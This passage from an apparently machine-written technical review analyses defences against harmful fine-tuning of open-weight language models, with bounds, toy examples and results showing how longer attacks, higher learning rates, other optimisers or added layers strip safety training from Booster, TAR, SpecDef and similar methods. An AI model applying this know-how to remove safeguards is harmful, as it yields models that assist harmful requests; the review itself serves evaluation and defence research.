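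For losses of other shapes, a short path still makes prediction possible. If the gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance, then an attack with displacement D can lower the harmful loss by at most

sD + LD²/2

A defence that flattens the harmful loss at the released weights reduces the first term. The second term does not depend on the starting slope, and it grows with the square of the displacement. For example, if a model's harmful loss falls from 1.70 to 1.68 over a simulated step of 0.1, the slope is about 0.2. With L set to 1 for illustration, the terms are 0.02 and 0.005 at a displacement of 0.1. At 2.2, the lower estimate above for the standard Booster attack, they are 0.44 and 2.42. Their sum exceeds the model's entire harmful loss, so the bound no longer limits how much of that loss the attack could remove.

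The bound only describes what could happen, and the loss may stay flat for much longer. In Huang and colleagues' standard attack, the Booster model's harmful loss fell slowly over about 2,000 steps and ended clearly above the undefended model's. So the gentle slope extended well beyond the radius Booster had simulated, at least for low-rank updates at a small learning rate.

### A plateau followed by a slope

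The harmful loss can slope gently at the released weights and still fall steeply further along an attacker's path. Zloczower and colleagues propose this as one possible mechanism for defences meant to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. The attack would make little progress at first, then reach a steeper region where the harmful loss falls quickly. They have not established this mechanism for every method. TAR, for instance, trains for refusals after a simulated attack and need not flatten the harmful loss.

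A model with a single weight is enough for an illustration. Let

h(w) = 1/(1 + exp(w − 5))

and count the attack as complete at w = 5, where h has fallen to 0.5. The curve is almost level near w = 0 and steepest at w = 5. Compare a model released at w = 0 with one released at w = 4:

| Released at | Drop in h from one step of 0.1 | Time to w = 5 under gradient flow | Steps of length 0.1 to w = 5 |
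|---|---|---|---|
| w = 4 | 0.0201 | 4.4 | 10 |
| w = 0 | 0.0007 | 158 | 50 |
| Ratio | 29 | 36 | 5 |

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the weight moves at a speed equal to the slope. An attack that starts at distance d from the end takes time exp(d) + 2d − exp(−d). The one-step test predicts this attack fairly well. It rates the model at w = 0 as 29 times as resistant, and the attack takes 36 times as long. An attacker whose steps all have the same length doesn't slow down on the plateau, however shallow it is, and needs only five times as many steps. AdamW rescales its steps, so it behaves more like this second attacker.

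Under gradient flow, the drop in h is also spread very unevenly over time. Moving from w = 0 to w = 1 takes about 96 of the 158 time units but produces only 2% of the total drop, so an evaluation at w = 1 would show almost no damage.

The simulated step also cannot show whether the loss stays nearly flat or steepens later. Suppose h fell in a straight line from w = 0 with the same initial slope, 0.00665. A fixed-step attacker would then need about 742 steps to lower h as much as it can in 50 steps on the curved loss, yet Booster's penalty would be nearly the same in both cases. The only local sign of the difference is the curvature, which is negative at w = 0 because the descent steepens. It contributes about 5% of the one-step drop and doesn't show where the steep part begins.

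This example has one weight and starts near the maximum of h. The real Booster model started with a lower harmful loss than the undefended one, so it was not on a high plateau like this. The example shows that a rapid collapse can follow a small first drop, but not how often this happens in language models.

### A path that turns

A simulated step may also point in a direction that the attack soon leaves. Plain gradient descent recomputes the gradient after every update, so its path bends wherever the gradient changes direction. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of how this bending can damage safety during harmless fine-tuning.

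They assume that safety depends on a small number of sensitive directions in weight space, and that the fine-tuning gradient g starts out almost perpendicular to them. Under gradient flow the displacement after time t is

w(t) − w(0) = −t g + (t²/2) Jg + smaller terms

where J is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The first term is the straight path that a single step would follow. The second is the bend, and it can point into the sensitive directions even if g does not. Movement in those directions then grows with t². Because the theory starts from weights where safety is already optimal, the damage grows with the square of that movement, and so with t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, as long as the approximation holds.

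A model with two weights, x and y, is enough to show the effect. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x(1 + y), let safety depend only on y, and start at x = y = 0. The gradient there points along x, so the first step leaves y at zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, y is 0.01 after two steps and 0.47 after ten. A longer first step would also leave y at zero, so in this case simulating a second step reveals a change in safety that a single step of any radius would miss.

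Harmful data is a more direct threat in this theory. If its gradient overlaps the sensitive directions from the start, the first step moves the weights along them and damage grows with t². This favours defences that simulate harmful steps, but Booster's simulated step leaves out any bending of the training path caused by the harmless data in a typical upload.

The experiments support only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated the sensitive directions from 100 safe answers and found that sensitivity was concentrated in a few of them. They then fine-tuned two small models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets and measured how much the total weight change from each run overlapped with those directions. In full-parameter fine-tuning, the overlap separated the datasets that damaged safety from the benign ones, with one exception. With LoRA, the relationship was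 unclear. They did not compute the bending term, which they say would take a prohibitive amount of computation, so the t⁴ law remains a theoretical result for very small steps near an idealised starting point. Their overlap score also uses the total weight change at the end of fine-tuning, so it is not evidence that the first step predicts the effect of the full fine-tuning.

### How far one real step goes

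The mismatch in distance can already be large after the attacker's first step. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a defence that simulates hundreds of steps, and compares it with Booster on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights. It gives Booster a radius of 0.02, the best of four values between 0.01 and 0.1. The paper's standard attack fine-tunes all the weights for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001.

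The following figures are arithmetic, not measurements. If AdamW moves each of 1.5 billion weights by the learning rate, the length of the step is

0.00001 × √1,500,000,000 ≈ 0.39

or about 19 times the radius. This is roughly a ceiling. Weights with no gradient, such as those for words absent from the batch, don't move, and later steps are usually shorter because successive gradients partly disagree. If all 2,000 steps had the full length, the displacement would be about 17 for unrelated directions and about 775 for a single shared direction. Those distances are some 900 and 39,000 times the radius.

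Length alone overstates the gap, because AdamW spreads its step over all the weights while Booster's step follows the direction of steepest descent. The comparison should use how far the AdamW step moves along that direction. If only 1% of the weights carried the whole harmful gradient, in equal shares, the AdamW step would still move about 0.04 along it, twice Booster's radius. Booster's step would move farther along it only if the gradient were concentrated in less than about 0.3% of the weights.

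The ratio of 19 also assumes that the radius covers all the model's weights. The comparison lists Booster's radius as 0.02 without stating which weights the norm covers. In Huang and colleagues' original experiments, safety training changed only rank-32 adapters, so their radius of 0.1 presumably applied to adapter entries. If the later comparison did the same, 0.02 and 0.39 are distances in different spaces, with no fixed conversion between them, because an adapter changes the model through the product of its two matrices. For an adapter with ten million entries, one AdamW step at the same learning rate would be at most 0.03 long, which is close to the radius. One real step may therefore be about as long as the simulated step or many times longer, depending on which weights the norm covers. Two thousand steps would far exceed the radius in either case.

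### A bound on the error from simulating too few steps

PATCHER gives a mathematical argument for simulating more steps. Let L₊ be the loss on safe answers and L₋ the attacker's loss. The attacker takes T steps of gradient descent on L₋ with learning rate η, and the defender simulates K ≤ T of them. Ideally, the defender would use the gradient of L₊ after all T steps, calculated with respect to the released weights. Instead, the defender uses the gradient of L₊ at the weights reached after K steps. The relative error, σ, is the length of the difference between these two gradients divided by the length of the ideal one. As long as σ is below 1, a small enough descent step using the substitute gradient still lowers L₊ after the full T-step attack.

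Proposition 1 states that

σ ≤ η [M₋T + M₊G(T − K)] + terms of order η²

The constants M₋ and M₊ limit how much the gradients of the two losses can change per unit of distance. G limits the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's along the steps the simulation leaves out.

The first term comes from ignoring how the attacked weights depend on the released ones, as Booster does. The resulting error is small for one short step but accumulates over the attack. The second term comes from stopping the simulation early. Each missing step moves the weights by η times the attacker's gradient, which is at most ηG times the defender's gradient. This changes the defender's gradient by at most M₊ times the distance moved. Summing these changes over the T − K missing steps gives the second term.

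The first term survives even if the defender simulates every step. The proof contains a more exact version of the bound, and for K = T it reads

σ ≤ (1 − ηM₋)⁻ᵀ − 1

If ηM₋ is 0.001 and T is 2,000, the right-hand side is about 6.4, far above 1, so the proposition doesn't guarantee that the update is useful. The guarantee holds at 2,000 steps only if ηM₋ is below about 0.00035. The order-η² terms in the simpler formula are small only if η shrinks while T stays fixed, which poorly fits an attacker who can keep adding steps.

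For a 2,000-step attack, increasing the number of simulated steps from one to 300 reduces the factor T − K from 1,999 to 1,700, or by 15%. If M₋ and M₊G were equal, the whole bound would shrink by about 7%. Going from no simulated steps to one reduces the second term by only 0.05%. These proportions fit poorly with the experiments. PATCHER's protection improved quickly between 50 and 300 simulated steps, though the second term falls by only 13% over that range. The gains then diminished, though the term keeps falling at the same rate. The paper attributes the slowdown to differences between the simulated and real attack data, but the proposition assumes there are none.

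The bound also assumes plain gradient descent with the same learning rate in the simulated and real attacks, whereas PATCHER trains with AdamW on small random batches. If a defence works well, the loss on safe answers is close to its minimum at the attacked weights, and its gradient there is small. The constant G must then be large, so the bound can become looser as the defence improves.

Most importantly, the inequality is an upper bound, so lowering it guarantees a smaller maximum error, but the actual error may stay the same or even grow. The inequality also concerns a defence that trains on safe answers at the attacked weights. Setting K to 1 therefore does not make it apply to Booster, which penalises a drop in harmful loss. Proposition 1 gives a reason to expect that longer simulations could help, but it does not quantify the benefit or prove that a one-step defence must fail.

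### Why the third premise does not follow

The argument for one-step defences ends with the premise that a model that resists one step resists the sequence. An attack's total effect on the harmful loss is the sum of the effects of its steps:

h(w₀) − h(w_T) = [h(w₀) − h(w₁)] + [h(w₁) − h(w₂)] + … + [h(w_{T−1}) − h(w_T)]

Booster's penalty keeps a simulated version of the first bracket small. The second bracket depends on the slope at w₁, which the attacker reaches only after release, when the penalty no longer applies. Zloczower and colleagues likewise argue that every defence they survey protects against a limited model of the attacker, and that nothing enforces the protection after release.

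Booster's 10,000 simulated steps all start on the defender's path to w₀, and the attacker leaves w₀ in another direction, so none of them starts at w₁. Smoothness still limits the slope at w₁, which can exceed the slope at w₀ by at most L times the distance between them. That limit grows with every further step, and no later update by the defender reduces it.

The premise would hold if the slope stayed below a limit s everywhere within a distance D of the released weights. An attack that stayed within that distance could then lower the harmful loss by at most sD, however many steps it took. If s were 0.2 and D were 2.2, the loss could fall by at most 0.44. SAM's original objective comes closer to this guarantee than Booster's, but its one-step approximation tests only one point. The radius in the main unlearning experiment was also only 0.01, far smaller than the distances above.

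## What happens when the attacker keeps training?

In published tests, one-step defences usually protect less as the attacker takes more steps. After a few thousand steps on purely harmful data, some defended models are about as harmful as undefended ones. The most evidence comes from Zloczower and colleagues, who attacked defended and undefended models in the same way and measured them repeatedly during the attack.

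### An attack measured at 21 points

They applied six defences to each of four open-weight chat models: Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B-beta. Four of the defences were Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP and SAM-based unlearning. The other two were VAA and SDD:

- **VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment)** starts with a trial run of harmful fine-tuning to find out which safety examples the model forgets. It then trains the model with SAM-style weight perturbations and gives more weight to whichever group of examples, forgotten or remembered, the model currently handles worse.
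- **SDD (self-degraded defence)** does not simulate an attack. It trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that later training on harmful answers will also damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

The attack used 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and no harmless data. It trained rank-16 LoRA adapters with AdamW for 3,375 steps, at a peak learning rate of 0.00001, 0.00003 or 0.0001. Each learning rate was applied to six defended versions and one undefended version of each model, for a total of 84 runs, 72 of them on defended models.

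Zloczower and colleagues saved each model at 21 checkpoints, spaced roughly logarithmically from the first step to the last. At each checkpoint, they measured harmfulness as the judge's average score, between 0 and 1, on 1,000 held-out prompts, and capability as the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests with 600 questions in total. They call the resulting graphs cost curves because the horizontal axis shows how much harmful text the attacker has trained on.

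The approach comes from research on adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a model. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues advised anyone testing a defence against such inputs to plot the attack's success against its number of iterations and check that doubling the iterations doesn't make the attack more successful. Booster's own results fail this check. On SST2, doubling the attack from 2,000 to 4,000 steps, with twice as much data, raised the attack success rate from 8.3% to 33.6%.

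### Where the runs ended

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases from 0.022 to 0.520. The average rise is about 70% of the undefended Llama-3.1's final score at the highest learning rate, which was 0.528. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training tokens as in the undefended model.

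The defences did worst on Llama-3.1. At the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, within 0.013 of the undefended one. An average over 1,000 prompts can have a standard error of up to about 0.016, so these differences are too small to show that any of the six defences still had an effect.

Harmfulness alone does not show whether the attacker got a useful model. The results that Zloczower and colleagues report for four other runs at the highest learning rate differ widely in capability:

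| Run | Harmfulness at end | Capability at release | Capability at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine clearly succeeded, raising the model's harmfulness from 0.013 and also increasing its capability. CTRAP is designed to make harmful training ruin the model, but the attack lowered its capability by only 0.073 and left it about as harmful as the undefended Llama-3.1.

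VAA on Qwen3 is a more ambiguous case. Its final capability of 0.255 is about chance level, since most of the questions have four options. By the paper's standard, such a model is useless to an attacker. But harmfulness had peaked at 0.363 earlier in the run, and an attacker who saves checkpoints can keep the best one. Judging VAA by its final checkpoint may therefore overstate its effectiveness.

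### The exception on Zephyr

VAA on Zephyr is the strongest counterexample to the general pattern. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint and learning rate, although the same attack brought CTRAP on Zephyr to 0.521.

This protection came with a large loss of capability. The VAA model scored 0.425 at release, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. If random guessing scores about 0.25, VAA kept about two-fifths of the undefended model's margin over guessing. A developer might not want to release such a model. The low capability also makes the harmfulness score harder to interpret. The judge rates how useful an answer is for the harmful request, so a model that complies but answers badly can get a low score.

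Low capability is probably not the whole explanation, though. Vaccine on Llama-2 and VAA on Qwen3 were only slightly more capable at release, and both became much more harmful under attack. The comparison is rough because the base models differ, but it suggests that VAA did more to Zephyr than weaken it.

It is unclear what that was, or whether it would happen again. The result comes from one defended model, trained with one random seed and attacked at three learning rates. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work on two other defences, RepNoise and TAR, in which changing details such as the random seed overturned the original conclusions. They also say they cannot tell whether VAA would hold on Zephyr under a longer attack.

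### "Higher than at release" is a weak criterion

The count of 72 out of 72 is less decisive than it sounds, because a defended model usually starts close to zero on the harmfulness scale and has much more room to get worse than to improve. A defence that kept 90% of its benefit would still count as a case of eroded resistance. Even VAA on Zephyr counts as one at all three learning rates.

The 72 runs are also not independent, because they come from 24 defended models, each attacked three times with the same data in the same order. Every defence and every attack used the same random seed. The general direction is consistent across four base models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences in final scores are not a reliable basis for ranking the defences.

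A more informative measure is the gap between the defended and undefended models after the same number of steps:

gap(t) = harmfulness of undefended model after t steps − harmfulness of defended model after t steps

A defence has stopped helping if the gap shrinks to zero, but it still has some value if the gap stays large while both models become more harmful. The cost curves show the undefended model in every panel, but Zloczower and colleagues report the final gap numerically only for Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where it was between 0.001 and 0.013. That result is much stronger evidence against the defences than the count of 72, but it covers only six runs. The caption for the Llama-3.1 curves describes the same convergence without limiting it to one learning rate.

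If most defences "delay" the attack, as claimed, the delay cannot be very long, because in most runs harmfulness rose over the same range of training tokens with and without a defence. Each later checkpoint is about 1.5 times as far into the attack as the one before, so a delay shorter than the gap between checkpoints could easily not show in the curves.

### What "longer" means in this study

The number of steps is a poor guide to how hard these attacks were. Zloczower and colleagues' attacks ran for 3,375 steps, less than half as long as the 7,000-step attack in Huang and colleagues' own tests of Booster. The data differed more. Booster's standard attack trains the model on 100 different harmful examples, each used 20 times over 2,000 steps. Zloczower and colleagues' attack uses 2,000 different harmful examples in its first 250 steps and 27,000, counting repeats, by the end.

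This also limits what we can learn from the study about training time alone. Every run used the same dataset, but during the first epoch each new batch contained new examples, so the amount of training and the variety of data grew together. Only the second and third epochs show the effect of further training on the same examples, and most of the defended models had begun to turn harmful before the second epoch.

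The learning-rate schedule makes both ends of the curves harder to interpret. The rate rises from zero over the first 337 steps, then falls along a cosine curve. Fifteen of the 21 checkpoints are in that initial rise. If the rise is linear, the first 104 steps add up to about 16 steps at the peak rate. A flat start to a curve may therefore reflect tiny weight updates rather than resistance, and an attacker with a shorter schedule could do the same damage in fewer steps. Zloczower and colleagues make the same point in their limitations.

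A similar problem affects the final epoch. If the cosine curve ends at zero, as is usual, the sum of the learning rates over all steps divides roughly as follows:

| Epoch | Steps | Share of the summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,125 | 54% |
| 2 | 1,126–2,250 | 39% |
| 3 | 2,251–3,375 | 7% |

AdamW's weight changes are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the third epoch probably moved the weights much less than the first. A flat curve at the end of the run therefore does not show that the model has stopped responding to harmful data. This matters most for VAA on Zephyr, where another 1,000 steps at the full learning rate would be a considerably harder test than the last 1,000 steps of the existing run.

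### Is the short simulated attack to blame?

Zloczower and colleagues argue that the defences erode because they were trained to protect only weights close to the released ones or within reach of the simulated attack, and an attacker who trains for long enough moves the model beyond those weights. The results are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out others.

To test whether simulating a longer attack makes a defence last longer, an experiment would have to vary the number of simulated steps and keep everything else the same. The study doesn't provide this test because its six defences vary so little in this respect. Apart from SDD, each uses one simulated step or one bounded perturbation, and unlike TAR, none of the six trains against a simulated attack of many steps. PATCHER's experiments come closer to a direct test because they vary the number of simulated steps.

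SDD simulates no attack, yet its protection also eroded on all four models, so simulated attacks being too short can't explain all the results. A simpler explanation that would cover all six defences is that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in the model, and enough examples of compliant answers may bring it back, whatever the defender simulated beforehand.

VAA used the same kind of one-step perturbation on every model, but under the highest learning rate it ended at or below 0.069 on Zephyr and at or above 0.515 on Llama-3.1. The simulated horizon therefore cannot explain the difference. VAA does get some information about a longer attack from its trial fine-tuning run, but it uses that run only to sort its training examples, and it did so on both models.

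The study also does not report how far the weights moved, so readers cannot check whether harmfulness rose when a model left the simulated radius, as the explanation would predict.

Some of the erosion may also come from how Zloczower and colleagues built the defences. For Vaccine, VAA, SDD and SAM-based unlearning, they chose the settings that did best on a combination of harmfulness and capability. For Booster and CTRAP, they used the last checkpoint saved before early stopping. SAM-based unlearning needed the largest changes. Fan and colleagues designed it to remove knowledge of biology, but the new version suppresses harmful answers in general. The new version also trained adapters on only two types of weight matrix, while the attack trained them on six. Fan and colleagues attribute the poor durability of RMU, an unlearning method that changes only three layers, to a similar mismatch.

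### Vaccine and RepNoise step by step

Unlike RepNoise, none of the six defences relies on removing harmful information from the model's activations. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tracked RepNoise, Vaccine and ordinary safety training during a milder attack, in which a tenth of the data was harmful and the model was trained using LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00002, in batches of ten for 20 epochs. The paper proposes a repair to apply after fine-tuning, so the team had a reason to look for weaknesses in earlier defences, but team member Tiansheng Huang also led the work on Vaccine and Booster.

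The three models started with different levels of harmful loss. With more steps, harmful loss fell and the attack success rate rose in all three, though more slowly in the two defended models. These measurements indicate that the two defences slow the attack without stopping it. Wang and colleagues go further than this evidence supports when they conclude that defending a model before fine-tuning is probably not the best approach.

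The benefit left at the end of training depended on the harmless part of the data. With school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the final attack success rate was 45.8% after ordinary safety training, 32.0% with RepNoise and 25.4% with Vaccine. With SST2, the rates were 55.5%, 61.5% and 53.8%. Vaccine therefore lowered the rate by 20 percentage points with GSM8K but by less than 2 with SST2, where RepNoise did worse than ordinary safety training alone.

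Wang and colleagues also found that the undefended model's attack success rate stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply in the last few hundred steps. Its harmful loss had fallen from the start and was levelling off by then. Someone who stopped the test before the rise could have concluded that ordinary safety training was enough. Because this pattern can occur without a one-step defence, seeing it in a defended model is not evidence that the attack has left a region the defence had flattened.

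### More steps or more data?

The *Booster* experiments give a rough measure of how much extra training a defence costs the attacker. Huang and colleagues tested several upload sizes, each for 20 epochs. Interpolating between their results for the undefended model gives the number of steps at which that model reached the same attack success rate as the defended one:

| Defence and harmless data | After 2,000 steps | After 3,000 steps | After 4,000 steps | After 5,000 steps |
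|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, SST2 | 1,730 | 2,660 | 3,280 | 3,980 |
| Booster, SST2 | under 1,000 | 1,320 | 2,000 | 2,570 |
| Vaccine, GSM8K | under 1,000 | 2,020 | 2,740 | not tested |
| Booster, GSM8K | under 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,830 | not tested |

On SST2, a Booster model after 4,000 fine-tuning steps was about as harmful as an undefended model after 2,000. Booster roughly doubled the training and data the attacker needed, and this factor stayed fairly steady as the attack grew. On GSM8K, the factor fell from more than two to about 1.4. Vaccine increased the training and data needed by only about a fifth on SST2 but did about as well as Booster on GSM8K.

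A factor of two matters more to a fine-tuning service than to a defender who releases the weights. The service can limit the size of an upload or the number of epochs, and Booster could prevent a lot of harm within those limits. But it is little obstacle to an attacker who has the weights. The standard 2,000-step run took Huang and colleagues about six minutes, so doubling the steps would add about six more, although the attacker would also need twice as many examples to match these tests.

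Booster's durability also depends on how much alignment data the developer uses. With 500 alignment examples, the attack success rate on SST2 was 12.2% after 1,000 steps and 71.8% after 5,000 steps. With the full set of 5,000 examples, the rates were 3.8% and 50.9%.

Steps and data grew together in all these runs. The results for SAM-based unlearning can separate the two, at least for very short attacks. Fan and colleagues either repeated 20 examples for several epochs or used more examples for one epoch. Pairing the runs in which the model saw the same total number of examples shows how much the variety of the data mattered:

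| Examples seen in total | How the attacker reached that total | WMDP accuracy, NPO alone | WMDP accuracy, NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 examples, 2 epochs | 60% | 37% |
| 40 | 40 examples, 1 epoch | 61% | 50% |
| 60 | 20 examples, 3 epochs | 63% | 41% |
| 60 | 60 examples, 1 epoch | 63% | 55% |

Without SAM, new and repeated examples had almost the same effect, perhaps because the model had already recovered nearly all the knowledge it could. With SAM, new examples restored much more knowledge than repeated ones. After 60 examples, SAM's advantage over NPO alone was 22 percentage points if the attacker had repeated 20 of them and 8 points if all 60 were different.

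An attacker who repeats a small dataset may make much less progress against a one-step defence than one who takes the same number of steps on varied data. Fan and colleagues tested this only on unlearned biology knowledge and over at most 60 steps, so the result may not carry over to refusals or to attacks lasting thousands of steps. If it does carry over, tests that lengthen an attack by repeating a few examples will overestimate how well a defence holds up.

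## Do learning rate, optimiser and low-rank or full updates matter?

The learning rate, the optimiser and the choice between low-rank and full updates all matter, sometimes more than the number of steps. In one test, a model defended with TAR recovered almost no hazardous knowledge in 510 steps, but recovered most of it in 126 steps when the learning rate was five times higher. Booster reduced the harm from low-rank attacks in its original tests, but made almost no difference when an attacker updated all the weights of a smaller model.

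### What a step count leaves out

With AdamW, ten steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 can move the weights about as far as 100 steps at 0.00001, so the learning rate summed over all steps is a better rough measure of how far an attack can move the weights than the number of steps. Over 2,000 steps, a cosine schedule that ends at zero gives half the sum of a constant schedule at the full rate.

An attacker can't raise the learning rate η indefinitely. On a quadratic loss with curvature κ, plain gradient descent multiplies the slope by 1 − ηκ at each step, so it diverges if ηκ exceeds 2. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the learning rate must stay below 0.02. At 0.01, training reaches the bottom of the steep direction in one step but needs about 6,900 steps to halve the slope in the shallow one. AdamW scales each weight's change separately, which reduces this imbalance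 only if the steep and shallow directions roughly match individual weights.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports that larger batches weakened full-parameter attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B after ordinary safety training. Raising the batch size from 4 to 16 lowered the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, from 51% to 32%. With Booster, the rate barely changed, from 55% to 52%. One might expect larger batches to strengthen the attack, because they make successive steps point in more similar directions and, at a fixed number of steps, expose the model to more data.

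The same learning rate can produce steps of very different sizes under different optimisers. AdamW can move every entry of a weight matrix by about the learning rate. Muon, a newer optimiser, gives each matrix an update that is equally strong in all directions. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, the length of an AdamW step can be 4,096 times the learning rate, while that of a Muon step is 64 times the learning rate unless the program rescales it.

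This difference may explain why, in the same experiments, the undefended model's average attack success rate was 51% with AdamW and 56% with RMSProp, a related optimiser, but only 7% with Muon. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, also found Muon slow at a learning rate of 0.00001, where it restored a Llama-3.1-8B model's hazardous knowledge to only 29% accuracy in 765 steps. At 0.00005, it passed 60% in about 316 steps. Testing a model against Muon at AdamW's usual learning rate is therefore a poor guide to how it would withstand a well-tuned Muon attack.

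### The same defences at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues also varied the learning rate while relearning biology knowledge from WMDP, the benchmark in the SAM-based unlearning tests. They counted the steps until accuracy passed 60% and averaged over three random seeds. The table gives the results for some of the defences, with the final accuracy where a run never reached the target:

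| Llama-3.1-8B model | Accuracy at start | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48% | 93 steps | 30 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| RepNoise | 33% | 47% after 510 | 40 steps | 30 steps | 33 steps |
| NPO alone | 28% | 51% after 510 | 66 steps | 40 steps | 46 steps |
| NPO with SAM | 28% | 46% after 510 | 73 steps | 43 steps | 63 steps |
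| TAR | 29% | 31% after 510 | 126 steps | 66 steps | 66 steps |

Someone who tested only the lowest rate for about 500 steps would conclude that all four defences work. At every other rate, all four failed in under 130 steps. One of them, RepNoise, is earlier work by the same lead author, Rosati.

SAM added very little here. Its largest advantage over NPO alone was 17 steps, at the highest learning rate, and NPO's own results varied by more than that between seeds. Fan and colleagues found a much larger benefit when the attacker repeated 20 examples, and a smaller one with more varied data. The two sets of tests also used different base models, so the data may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

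For TAR, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate is almost the same at learning rates of 0.000005 and 0.00001 (0.00063 and 0.00066), so the summed learning rate predicts the outcome quite well in that range, but not outside it. At 0.000001, the 510 steps add up to 0.00051, about four-fifths as much, but accuracy rose by only two percentage points. At 0.00003, the attack needed a sum three times as large.

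The undefended model started much closer to 60%, so the ratio of defended to undefended step counts exaggerates the delay. The slowest successful attack in the table took only 126 steps, compared with 2,000 in Booster's standard test.

### Slowing an attacker by raising the curvature

Rosati and colleagues propose a theory of why defences delay training. In their first result, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate brings the length of the gradient down to ε if the number of steps k satisfies

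k ≥ (L ‖w₀ − w*‖)² / ε²

where w* is the stationary point that training approaches and L is the largest curvature. The formula leaves a defender two quantities to increase, the distance to w* and the curvature. Fine-tuning usually starts close to a good solution for the new task, so they focus on curvature. Higher curvature forces the attacker to use a lower learning rate. Strictly, the formula gives a number of steps that is sufficient, and an attacker may need fewer, so raising it doesn't prove that an attack will take longer.

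The theory also suggests a weakness in defences that flatten the harmful loss. Dividing the whole loss by ten makes every gradient ten times smaller, but an attacker who multiplies the learning rate by ten follows exactly the same path. AdamW rescales its own steps, so an attacker who uses it doesn't need to change the learning rate. Rosati and colleagues therefore expect simple flattening to fail, though they allow that more selective flattening might help.

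Flattening could matter more when an upload is mostly harmless, because the optimiser scales the combined gradient and a smaller harmful component stays small relative to the rest. This may be one reason Booster did better in its own tests, with 10% harmful data, than in later tests with purely harmful data, though nobody has isolated the effect.

Rosati and colleagues' own method, SpecDef, makes the model more sensitive to weight changes instead. It multiplies the strongest components of a few weight matrices by a large factor α and inserts layers that cancel the change. For example, a model with one weight of 2 turns an input x into 2x. Replacing that weight with two successive weights, 2,000 and 0.001, leaves the output unchanged. But adding 0.00001 to the second weight now changes the output by 0.02x, 2,000 times as much as adding it to the original weight would. Fine-tuning at an ordinary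 learning rate then wrecks the model, and a rate low enough to avoid this may produce updates too small to register in the computer's number format.

With SpecDef applied at α = 10,000, relearning attacks made Llama-3.1-8B diverge within about ten steps at every learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.00003, and accuracy on WMDP stayed near 20%. Rosati and colleagues count a model as diverged when its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) has doubled. Before any attack, SpecDef changed scores on ordinary benchmarks by at most one percentage point.

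SpecDef did worse against harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails. At the lowest learning rate, it made the attack faster on average. The model without SpecDef took about 293 steps to exceed a harmfulness score of 60%, compared with an average of 33 steps at α = 1,000 and 13 at α = 10,000. Final scores with SpecDef were still above 60%, although at least one of the three runs diverged at each of these α values. Rosati and colleagues expected this speed-up at moderate α, because larger gradients speed up training until they destabilise it. Every run diverged at every learning rate only at α = 1,000,000, where scores were 4% or less.

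Changing the optimiser didn't overcome the defence when it was strong enough. Sophia and AdaHessian, which adjust their steps to estimated curvature, diverged in nearly all runs with α between 1,000 and 10,000. Muon was more resistant, and α = 1,000 even helped it, but it diverged in every run at α = 100,000. Rosati and colleagues report that the same three optimisers undid earlier defences very easily.

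An informed attacker can still defeat SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues prove that adding layers to the model can reverse the increase in curvature, with overhead that grows only linearly with model size. They tested this on a model with 360 million parameters. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning could remove the model's refusals in ten steps. With every layer defended at α = 10,000,000, the attacker needed a model about ten times as large, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The extra compute might stop a casual user but would be a minor burden for a determined group.

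They conclude that controlling the speed of training cannot make open weights secure, but the theorem applies only to defences that raise the curvature while leaving the model's outputs unchanged. Booster and SAM-based unlearning change the outputs and try to make the loss flatter, so the proof does not cover their failures, which were found by experiment.

### Small changes that reversed published results

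RepNoise and TAR had looked strong in their original evaluations. A model defended with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and describes it as the first method to withstand the paper's "rigorous red-teaming evaluation", which included 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

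Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated some of those attacks on the released models, at first changing only the random seed. The RepNoise code had fed in the examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. When they shuffled the examples and used five seeds, the published scores fell within the range of outcomes. But at learning rates of 0.00006 and 0.00008, the worst run left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat.

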